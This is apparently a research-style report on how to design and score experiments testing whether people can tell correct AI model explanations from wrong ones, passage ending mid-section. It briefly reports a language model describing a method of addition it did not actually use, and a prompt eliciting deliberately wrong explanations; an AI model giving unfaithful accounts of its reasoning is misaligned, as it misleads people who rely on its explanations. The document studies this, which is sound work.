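# Testing whether people can tell correct model explanations from wrong ones

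## What it means for a model's explanation to be correct

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of ways to show people why a model gave a particular output. For example, when a credit model turns down a loan application, the applicant might receive a short list of reasons. Such explanations can be wrong, and people can fail to notice. To find out how often people miss wrong explanations, researchers use recognition tasks, in which participants see explanations whose correctness the researchers already know and say which ones are correct. Many other experiments instead measure decision accuracy, which is the share of cases in which a person reaches the right final answer with a model's help.

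A recognition task needs an answer key, so researchers have to decide what makes an explanation correct. This is difficult, partly because explanations come in very different forms.

### Forms of explanation

Feature attributions, one of the most common forms of explanation, mark the parts of the input that mattered to the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe them as importance scores, one for each pixel, word or point in time, usually shown as a heatmap over the input. In their experiment, participants saw a line graph in which colour marked the stretch that had supposedly led a simulated AI to choose Class A over Class B.

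Other systems justify a label by showing similar examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new photograph of a bird using the stored photographs that most resemble it, which also serve as the explanation. These photographs can look like good matches and still mislead. When one such classifier labelled California gulls as western gulls, 21 users failed to reject the label. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) puts this pair first in its list of confusing birds for that classifier.

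Rules are a third form of explanation. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) mentions decision sets, which are groups of independent if-then rules. An invented rule for the credit model is "if the applicant missed two payments in the past year, refuse the loan." A reader can check whether the rule fits the applicant and whether the model's other decisions are consistent with it.

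Language models explain their answers in prose, either after the answer or in a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a one-line example in a prompt that tells a model to answer correctly but give a wrong explanation. In the example, the answer is 4, and the explanation is that two and two make five because of carrying.

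### Four questions a participant may be answering

Someone who reads "Is this explanation correct?" under a model's output could take it in at least four ways:

- Is the model's answer right?
- Is the explanation sound? Its factual claims must be true, and its steps must support the answer.
- Does the explanation support the answer? Here it is enough that the answer would follow if the claims were true.
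- Is the explanation faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output?

An explanation can be sound and support a correct answer, yet be unfaithful to how the model reached that answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. Two computations ran in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other working out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the one and add the tens. That method does give 95, but as far as anyone can tell, the model didn't use it. Anthropic cautions that its own technique captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. A participant may therefore have good grounds for marking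 the explanation correct, because its reasoning is sound, or for marking it wrong, because it doesn't seem to describe what the model did.

*Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) used a word puzzle in which the right answer came with a wrong explanation. The solver has to discard one word from a set, and the right choice is "flowers", because all the other words are names of flowers. Participants were shown that choice with the explanation that the other words are colours. This reason would support the answer if it were true, but it is false, so the explanation is unsound. Faithfulness does not apply here, because the team built a mock-up of ChatGPT and fixed its replies in advance.

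An explanation can lead smoothly from a false claim to a wrong answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares the explanations that a smaller and a larger Qwen model gave for one medical exam question. Both are fluent and confident, with the same length and form, but they differ on a single anatomical fact that determines the answer. A reader who does not know the anatomy cannot tell from the text which explanation is correct.

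Some evaluations of written reasoning already keep these questions apart. The instructions in *Beg to Differ* (2025) require the evaluator to name the answer option that a piece of reasoning supports, or "unknown" if it doesn't clearly support any, and only then to mark errors in it. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes four criteria. A step is grounded if it agrees with the facts in the question or its documents, and valid if it follows from earlier steps without error. It is coherent if the text has already introduced whatever the step relies on, and it has utility if it helps to reach the right answer. Groundedness and validity together come close to soundness. The survey also notes that many papers use "faithful" for text that is logically consistent with its source, while others use it for text that reflects the model's internal process.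 This report uses "faithfulness" only in the second sense.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

An answer and its explanation can each be correct or wrong, which gives four combinations. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) sorted earlier research on AI-assisted decisions into these combinations in *Don't Be Fooled*. The table shows how many studies they placed in each cell, with an illustrative case. Two studies appear in both cells of the right-hand column.

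| | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 10 studies. Case: 36 + 59 = 95, by carrying the one (sound, though unfaithful) | 3 studies. Case: discard "flowers" because the other words are colours |
| **Wrong answer** | 11 studies. Case: true symptoms that point to the wrong illness | 4 studies. Case: a false anatomical fact that leads to the wrong option |

Whether a correct explanation can accompany a wrong answer (the lower left cell) depends on what "correct" means. If it means faithful, it can. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can get a prediction wrong while its explanation accurately reflects the reasoning behind the mistake. If it means sound, and the steps are strict deductions, the answer cannot be wrong, because valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion.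 But where evidence only makes an answer likely, as in medicine, a sound explanation can still lead to a wrong answer. Models can also fail to connect a good reason with its answer. In *Jev-ToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about other people's minds, models chose both an answer and a reason from supplied options. A Llama model picked the right reason with the wrong answer 23.8% of the time, and the right answer with the wrong reason 13.0% of the time.

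Right answers with faulty reasoning are common elsewhere too. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the correct answers came with reasoning that fell below the paper's quality threshold. The pattern is not confined to these models, which are weak by present standards. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, describes a model that diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis with 95% accuracy, while experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its reasoning traces. If both figures cover the same patients, at least 63% of the cases combined a right diagnosis with a faulty step. One bad step does not necessarily invalidate a long explanation, so these figures probably overstate how many explanations a careful reader would reject outright.

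An incorrect explanation can do harm even when the model's answer is right, partly because people learn from it. Spitzer and colleagues imagine a student who asks an AI assistant how to tell two architectural styles apart, gets correct labels with incorrect reasons, learns the reasons and fails the exam. Their experiment with 160 people found that this kind of harm does occur once people no longer have the AI. A poor explanation can also lead someone to reject correct advice, which Cabitza and colleagues call the "XAI halo effect". In its counterpart, the "white-box paradox", a persuasive explanation leads someone to accept wrong advice.

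Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when nobody can fully specify what a system should do. A lender, for example, may want a model that does not discriminate but have no complete definition of discrimination to test it against, so the lender inspects the model's reasons. If the stated reasons are false, a correct decision about one applicant does not help much, because the lender wanted to check the reasons, and those reasons bear on the next applicant too.

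### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most later work relies on a distinction from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which argues for keeping two existing terms separate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

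Plausibility is also independent of soundness. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged several models' answers to problems about digital circuits. On seven of the questions, no model matched the official solution, yet 68% of the students' judgments labelled an incorrect response as correct. The students were asked which model had the correct answer, which may have nudged them towards naming one, so the figure is best read as a sign of how convincing wrong answers can be. Plausibility depends on the reader's expertise too. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary in a flawed medical explanation may persuade a lay reader, while a doctor would spot the flaw.

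Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. This bears directly on recognition tasks, since it means that human judgments measure plausibility instead. Better performance with an explanation doesn't show that the explanation is faithful either, and they invented a system to show this. When the system's output is correct, its heatmap highlights random content words, and when the output is incorrect, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon prefer the nicer-looking heatmaps, trust the correct outputs and make better decisions, even though none of the heatmaps accurately describes what the model did.

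The argument is strong when nobody knows how the model works, but weaker when the experimenter does. Baer and colleagues simulated both their data and their classifier, so they knew exactly which part of each graph determined the label and could make the coloured region overlap with it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. This kind of setup lets researchers score people's judgments of faithfulness against an answer key that doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

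The percentages raise a further difficulty that Jacovi and Goldberg had foreseen, which is that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation approximates a complicated process and always loses something, so a critic can find a counterexample to almost any method. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is and whether that is enough for its purpose. A yes-or-no recognition task needs a cutoff, so the experimenter has to decide whether, for example, a heatmap with 85% overlap counts as correct.

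Researchers disagree even about how to measure whether a written explanation is correct. A standard test removes the words that an explanation picks out as important and checks whether the model's output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this works badly for language models, whose output can vary between runs on the same input or change when a comma is removed. A model may also keep its answer after the important words are removed, because it can draw on what it learned in training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In its experiments, other models were given models' self-explanations and predicted how the models that wrote them would behave. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is evidence that the explanations contain useful information, but it doesn't show that they describe the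 process that produced the output. The schoolbook explanation of 36 + 59 would help anyone predict that a model will answer 95, even if the model computed the sum another way.

### Evaluation with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim had earlier proposed the classification of experiments that the field usually uses. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also involves people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the explanation by a formal property, such as how few features it contains.

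They suggested three designs for the simplified tasks. In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is true. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different output. The forced choice looks most like a recognition task, but it only records which explanation participants prefer, whereas a recognition task has a correct answer that they can get wrong.

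Early experiments seldom had such a fact to score against. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that these experiments had focused on trust, preferences and satisfaction. Such ratings are poor guides to an explanation's quality. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), participants found one type of machine-generated explanation less helpful than explanations written by people, but performed best with it, possibly because it made them more suspicious. Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings tracked their ability to predict the AI only when the explanations were fully correct.

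Decision accuracy is a firmer measure, but it can rise for reasons unrelated to the explanation. A person who accepts every output of a model that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without reading any explanations. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises this doubt about studies in which explanations seemed to help, because the models were much better at the task than the people, and the explanations may have just persuaded people to follow them. Simulation tasks avoid that problem, but people can do well on them while misunderstanding the model. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

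## How to design and score a recognition task

Suppose researchers want to test whether fluent writing makes people accept more wrong explanations. They prepare a plain and a fluent version of each explanation, show participants a mix of correct and wrong ones, and ask which are correct. Before collecting judgments, they have to define "correct", build an answer key, choose how participants will respond, decide how many explanations will be wrong, and plan the analysis.

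### What participants judge

The team has to pick one kind of correctness (a right answer, soundness, support for the answer or faithfulness), name it in the question, and include items where it differs from the others. If every right answer comes with a sound explanation and every wrong answer with an unsound one, participants can get a perfect score by checking only the answers.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, demonstrated the problem with AI models as the judges. Eight language models looked for errors in 237 solutions to hard physics questions, both with and without the right answer in front of them. Having the answer raised their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, from 0.637 to 0.796. The share of faulty solutions they flagged rose by about 30 percentage points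 when the solution's answer was wrong, but did not improve when its answer was right. The researchers then told seven of the models that a solution's wrong conclusion was the right answer. The share of these solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the models had the true answer, which suggests that they had largely been comparing each solution's conclusion with the answer they were given.

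People who know the answer can take the same shortcut, so a test of soundness needs unsound explanations that reach the right answer. These can be scarce. Only 24 of the 237 solutions had both a right answer and a reasoning error.

In many experiments on explanations, participants judge only the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates saw an AI's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with various kinds of explanation, and judged whether each answer was correct. This measures how explanations affect people's acceptance of answers, but not how often people accept wrong explanations, because someone can notice a flaw in the reasoning and still rightly accept the answer.

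### Sources of true labels

Researchers can create a wrong explanation by planting an error in a correct one. They then know exactly where the error is, and can compare people's reactions to the same explanation with and without it. Lim, Shin and Hong planted errors this way in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), which compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning, using problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six. They put one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 solutions and checked each solution by hand.

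A drawback of planted errors is that they may differ from the ones models make. *DataTrace* (2026) compared planted and real faults in a different task, in which AI models had to find out why a data-processing system had failed. No type of fault appeared in both sets. Three models ranked in the same order on both, but GPT-5 found the cause of 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the real ones. This is thin evidence, from only three models and ten real incidents, but it suggests that planted errors are safer for comparing conditions than for estimating how often people will miss errors in practice.

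The unedited explanations also need checking. Of Yeadon and colleagues' 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) were faulty. A team that labelled all 154 as correct would penalise the participants who read most carefully.

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on the model, so planting an error in the text does not settle it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from the features that the model uses. On real photographs, researchers usually don't know which features the model uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that they can't treat the outline of a bird in a photograph as the true explanation, because the classifier may also rely on the background. The paper instead uses a model trained on geometric shapes pasted onto crowded scenes from the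 *Where's Waldo?* books, and assumes that the model will use the shapes.

That assumption can fail, because different models can fit the same data equally well for different reasons. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore pairs artificial data with models whose rules the researchers write themselves, so they know how each model works. Baer and colleagues' simulated classifier gives the same certainty. Such models are very simple, though, and people may judge explanations of them differently from explanations of a large language model. Other researchers train a model with a deliberate defect and test whether explanations help people find it.

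Experts can label the errors that models make on their own, but they may disagree about where the first error occurs. Yeadon and colleagues used physicists, and in their pilot study six annotators read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first false one. Much of the disagreement concerned exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and abandons it. The researchers decided to count false claims made during such attempts as errors, but not the decision to abandon an approach.

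In 16 of the 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely, the benchmark's own answer was incorrect or made no physical sense. For the main study, they combined the physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two AI models, and the lead author settled disputes without seeing which side had proposed which label. The lead author set the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning, so the labels that matter most for testing soundness depend heavily on one person's judgment.

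Expert labels also cannot show whether an explanation reflects what the model relied on, however many experts provide them. A physicist can find a false step in a derivation without being able to see whether the model used that step. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that comparing explanations with human annotations tests plausibility, while comparing them with data that allow only one rationale can test faithfulness.

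A program can label some claims as correct or wrong by redoing the arithmetic, running the code or checking a formal proof line by line. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built 19 tasks around facts that a program can check. In one task, a user wants an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service, and an assistant recommends either a place that meets all the requirements or one whose listed price tier is too high. The label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation, but it covers only the recommendation, and the wrong version differs on a single, easily checked attribute. Formal proofs have a similar gap, because the program checks the formal version while participants usually read a prose version, which may contain its own mistake.

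### Response formats

In a yes/no task, participants see one explanation at a time and accept or reject it. This resembles ordinary use, where people seldom see a correct and a wrong explanation side by side. But the responses reflect both how well people can tell correct explanations from wrong ones and how readily they say yes.

A forced-choice task removes the second influence, participants' readiness to accept explanations. Participants see one correct explanation with one or more wrong ones and pick the correct one, so they cannot accept everything. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that this format can only measure how well people discriminate. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) used both formats and hid the class names so that participants couldn't answer from prior knowledge.

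Ratings give more information than yes-or-no answers. If participants rate each explanation from 1 (certainly wrong) to 6 (certainly correct), the team can count only a 6 as acceptance, then a 5 or 6, and so on. Each cutoff gives one acceptance rate for correct explanations and one for wrong ones. Plotting these pairs produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is 0.5 if people are guessing and 1 if they are perfect, and it estimates how often they would choose correctly between one correct and one wrong explanation.

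Converting ratings into yes-or-no judgments requires a cutoff, and the results depend on where it is set. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts how far they agreed with an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. Agreement averaged 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for the correct assessments. If a score of 2 or lower counts as an objection, the experts objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct assessments. A higher cutoff would raise both figures. The experts also seldom acted on their doubts, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

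Participants can also be asked to locate the error. Lim and colleagues gave them a choice of "No error", each numbered step, and "I cannot determine". When the reasoning was an ordinary chain of thought, participants picked the faulty step in 95.5% of the faulty solutions and reported errors in 7.7% of the correct ones. These figures were 90.5% and 20.8% when the reasoning was a series of subproblems. Counting only located errors would have missed most of that difference. Each of the 50 participants did the error task on one problem presented in all six formats, so they could compare solutions. People who see a single explanation would probably do worse.

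Asking judges to locate the error helps separate detection from vague suspicion. Chen and colleagues, who used AI models as judges, found that when the judges rejected a wrong restaurant recommendation, they named the requirement it actually broke 98% of the time. But judges can also locate errors that don't exist. Yeadon and colleagues found that giving models a false answer that contradicted a sound solution raised the share of sound solutions the models flagged by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models placed the supposed error at a step before the conclusion.

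An "unsure" option complicates the scoring. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people tried to tell AI teammates from human ones, reported "unsure" responses separately rather than counting them as either answer. Suppose participants accept 30 of 100 wrong explanations, reject 30 and are unsure about 40. They accept 30% of all the wrong explanations, but 50% of those they either accepted or rejected. Researchers should decide whether to include unsure responses in the denominator before they see the data.

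### Hit rate, false acceptance, sensitivity and bias

Two proportions fully describe the results of a yes/no task. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct explanations that participants accept. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong explanations that they accept. Both are needed, because someone who accepts everything has a perfect H and someone who rejects everything has an F of zero.

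Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that each explanation gives the reader some impression of correctness, which is stronger on average for correct explanations but varies a good deal, so that the two sets of impressions overlap. The reader accepts any explanation whose impression exceeds a threshold. Two measures follow:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong explanations make, and it is 0 when people can't tell them apart. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. People lean towards accepting explanations when c is negative and towards rejecting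 them when it is positive.

Some studies use the opposite convention and count rejecting something wrong as a hit. Chen and colleagues do this, so their "false alarm" is the rejection of a correct recommendation, and a negative c in their results means a tendency to reject. Switching between the two conventions reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. In the terms used here, the experts in *EduPanel* had a hit rate of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 56%. Their d′ was therefore about 1.13 and their c about −0.72, which indicates a strong tendency to accept.

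The formulas assume that the two sets of impressions are normally distributed and vary equally. If either assumption is wrong, a change in the threshold alone can change d′. Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers can test these assumptions with ratings but not with yes/no data. Some researchers prefer measures that don't assume normal distributions, such as A′ for sensitivity. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies such measures to recommender systems' explanations.

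Small experiments have another problem, because z is infinite for rates of 0 and 1. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items, separately for correct and wrong explanations. With four explanations of each kind, a participant who makes no mistakes then gets H = 4.5/5 = 0.9 and F = 0.5/5 = 0.1, which gives a d′ of 2.56, the highest score possible in that experiment.

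### A worked example

Suppose that the team testing fluent writing gets the following results. The figures are invented.

| | Plain explanations | Fluent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False acceptance rate (F) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.16 | −0.64 |
| Right judgments if 80% of explanations are correct | 78% | 82% |
| Right judgments if 50% of explanations are correct | 75% | 70% |

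For the plain explanations, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 1.37, and halving their sum and reversing the sign gives a c of −0.16. For the fluent explanations, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is 1.28 and c is −0.64. Fluency barely affected people's ability to tell correct explanations from wrong ones, but it made them much more willing to accept both kinds.

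Suppose that 80 of every 100 explanations are correct. With plain writing, people correctly accept 64 of these and reject 14 of the 20 wrong ones, for 78 correct judgments. With fluent writing, they accept 72 and reject 10, for 82. Accuracy rises by four points, but the false acceptance rate also rises, from 30% to 50%. At these acceptance rates, fluent writing raises accuracy when more than two-thirds of the explanations are correct and lowers it when fewer are.

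A forced-choice task would also hide the change. If the theory's assumptions hold, people with these values of d′ would pick the correct explanation from a pair about 83% of the time with plain writing and 82% with fluent writing.

The small fall in d′ may be due to chance. If each condition has 100 independent judgments of correct explanations and 100 of wrong ones, the fall of just under 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.29. The difference in c is 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.14, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

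Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, some with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But an AI recommendation lowered c by 0.19 compared with no help, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, so those participants needed less evidence to say a theme was present. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but were just as prone to this shift.

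The choice of measure can also change how a result looks. Palod and colleagues conclude that only explanations arguing both for and against the AI's answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With these two-sided explanations, participants accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.54. With the model's full reasoning, they accepted 75.0% and 54.0%, which gives a d′ of about 0.57. With no explanation, d′ was about 0.16. By this measure, the full reasoning helped people discriminate as much as the two-sided explanations did, but it also made them more willing to accept answers overall (c was about −0.39, against −0.19 with the two-sided explanations). Each condition had only roughly 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so all these differences in d′ could be due to chance.

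Palod and colleagues' main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept, but one can rise while the other falls. One-sided explanations, which only argued for the answer, raised the false acceptance rate from 54.2% to 58.0% compared with no explanation. They lowered false trust from 47.3% to 43.9% because people also accepted many more right answers. False trust also depends on how many wrong answers the researchers include.

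### The share of wrong explanations

Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right and four wrong answers, so that nobody could do well by always trusting the AI. An even split also balances the precision of the two estimates, because with a fixed number of items, a larger share of wrong explanations makes the estimate of F more precise and the estimate of H less precise.

Wrong explanations may be much rarer outside the laboratory, and rarity changes how people judge. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When targets appeared in 1–30% of images rather than about half, people became much less willing to report one. The criterion c shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity d′ did not change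 reliably. Small studies tended to find the largest shifts, so the true average may be lower. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people labelling data. In one experiment, they missed more than half the targets when 10% of the items were targets.

If people miss more wrong explanations when these are rare, as they do with weapons in luggage, an experiment in which half the explanations are wrong will underestimate how often people accept wrong ones in everyday use. But this may depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback, and the effect reversed. As one category became rarer, people included more borderline items in it. Judging explanations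 resembles sorting at least as much as searching, and AI users seldom get prompt feedback. To predict everyday behaviour, a team should therefore vary the share of wrong explanations between groups and match the feedback to what users normally get.

Payment can add to the problem. Palod and colleagues paid $3 for taking part and $0.25 for each right judgment, to encourage people to think about the answers. With an even split of right and wrong answers, this rewards accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones equally. If 80% of the explanations were correct, the same payment would give participants a reason to accept more explanations, including wrong ones. Someone with the plain-writing d′ of 1.37 would earn the most by setting c at about −1.0, which means accepting 96% of the correct explanations and 63% of the wrong ones.

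### Telling people to look for errors

Participants who are asked to find errors can infer that there are some. They are likely to read more closely, which could raise d′, and to become more suspicious, which lowers both F and H. The clearest evidence about the effect of instructions comes from other tasks. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work on juries, where different definitions of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. They also describe radiologists who disagreed about the same X-rays at least partly because they used different thresholds. Radiologists were later instructed to check all the images with a low threshold for suspicion, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

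Chen and colleagues told their AI judges to act as independent quality-control reviewers and warned them that the assistant was sometimes wrong. The judges rejected nearly every wrong recommendation, but the strictest judge also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations that had no explanation and 96% of those with the most detailed explanation. All the judges received the same instructions, so the study cannot show how much the warning contributed to these rejections.

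Some researchers hide the purpose of the task. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied whether people notice when a model disputes a false statement. It presented the task as a check on the quality of the model's suggestions so that participants would not be looking for false claims. This is closer to ordinary reading, but participants who never consider whether a statement is true may miss errors they could easily have found. To measure the effect of the instructions, a team can randomly assign people to rate how helpful the explanations are or to look for errors, and then ask both groups the same question about correctness. A change in c alone would mean that the instruction to look for errors had made people more suspicious but no better at spotting them.

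### Controls and exclusions

People may accept many wrong answers without any explanation, so a high false acceptance rate alone does not show that the explanations persuaded them. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they had no explanation, and one-sided explanations added only about four percentage points. When participants judge the explanation itself, a condition without one is impossible, so the team needs other comparisons. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), a study of AI models that judge answers about images, used generic explanations with no specific content and explanations that belonged to something else as controls. If people accept these as often as specific ones, they are probably responding to the mere presence of an explanation.

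The plain and fluent versions must also make the same claims and be about the same length, or the team will not know what caused the difference. Each participant should see only one version of an explanation, with the versions rotated across participants. Prior knowledge is another possible cause. Palod and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with each problem before showing them the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly uses the participant's own initial decision, counting people as accepting or rejecting advice only where that decision differed from the AI's.

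Online participants may also rush or look things up. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) excluded 17 of 140 students: 14 who failed an attention check, one who had consulted outside sources, and two who averaged less than five seconds per response. Speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness, however. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), people answered faster as the session went on, but their accuracy stayed about the same. A strict time limit could make the task measure reading speed instead of judgment, so it makes sense mainly when the situation being studied also involves time pressure. The team should set any time limit and the exclusion rules in advance.

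### Variation between participants and items

Participants differ in how well they spot errors and how readily they accept explanations. Some errors are also obvious, while almost everyone misses others. Suppose an experiment includes four wrong explanations, and people accept three of them 10% of the time and the fourth 90% of the time. The false acceptance rate is 30%, but it would have been 10% if the team had replaced the fourth with another easy item. Recruiting a thousand more participants would not fix this, because they would all judge the same four items.

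*Intuitive Logic Revisited* points out that research on reasoning usually aims to learn about a whole class of problems from the few in the experiment. The problems are therefore a sample, just as the participants are, and the analysis has to account for both. Palod and colleagues' choice of problems reflects the same concern. Four of the eight were the same for everyone, which made the comparison between kinds of explanation fair. The other four were drawn at random from a larger set, so that the results did not depend on a handful of problems.

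A mixed-effects model estimates both kinds of variation together. *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* gives an equation that, with a small change of scale, fits a recognition task:

z(probability that participant j accepts explanation i) = −c + d′x + u + vx + w

Here x is +½ for a correct explanation and −½ for a wrong one. The terms u and v describe how far participant j differs from the average in readiness to accept (u) and in sensitivity (v), and w describes how readily people accept explanation i compared with others with the same label. To compare plain and fluent writing, the team adds terms that let c and d′ differ between the two. Fluency may affect some people or some explanations more than others, so its effect should also be allowed to vary across both, as *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* recommends for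 experiments of this design. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for multilevel models of this kind over separate calculations for each person.

A simpler method is to resample whole items. Yeadon and colleagues had 79 questions with three solutions each. To estimate uncertainty, they repeatedly drew 79 questions at random, with replacement, and kept each question's solutions together. Solutions to the same question shared a problem and a level of difficulty, so treating all 237 as independent would have made the results look more precise than they were. The intervals cover variation between questions but not between judges, because the researchers chose the eight AI judges deliberately and did not treat them as a sample. An experiment with people usually aims to generalise to other people, so it would have to resample participants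 too.

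## Experiments with image explanations and rules

Many of the best-known experiments on explanations use photographs or short sets of rules, and the earliest predate language models that write explanations in prose. Most ask participants to judge the model's answer, not the explanation.

### Checking an answer against rules

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked people to check recommendations against if-then rules describing what an imaginary alien likes to eat in different circumstances. For example, an alien who is calm, or who is grumpy on a rainy day, wants dairy or vegetables. In the verification task, participants read the rules, the alien's circumstances and a suggested meal, and said whether the meal fitted the rules. The meal fitted in half the questions, so guessing would have scored 50%. A parallel version used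 medicines instead of food. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

This task tests one of the four kinds of correctness, whether the explanation supports the answer. The rules were never wrong, because the researchers wrote them by hand and the rules defined what the alien wanted. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would notice a false rule or one that the system doesn't follow.

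The researchers varied the length of the rules and the number of new concepts. A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules. Some versions named each combination, while others spelled it out every time. Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra line about one second. Naming a concept slowed people by 8 to 13 seconds compared with spelling it out, possibly because the definitions made the rules harder to scan. These averages cover verification and two other tasks, in which people chose a meal themselves or said whether a change in circumstances would affect the alien's satisfaction. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier experiment that used only the verification task, also found that added complexity made people slower and less satisfied.

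None of these features had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The closest was the number of foods or medicines that each rule allowed. Each additional item lowered the odds of a right answer by 11–13%, but this could be due to chance given how many effects the researchers tested. They also told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people could make up for harder rules by taking longer. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy was much lower. The participants were also unusually capable, because Lage and colleagues analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mostly excluding those who had failed practice questions.

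### Heatmaps and prototypes

Kim and colleagues ran 19 experiments, each with 50 people recruited online, to compare four ways of explaining an image classifier's predictions:

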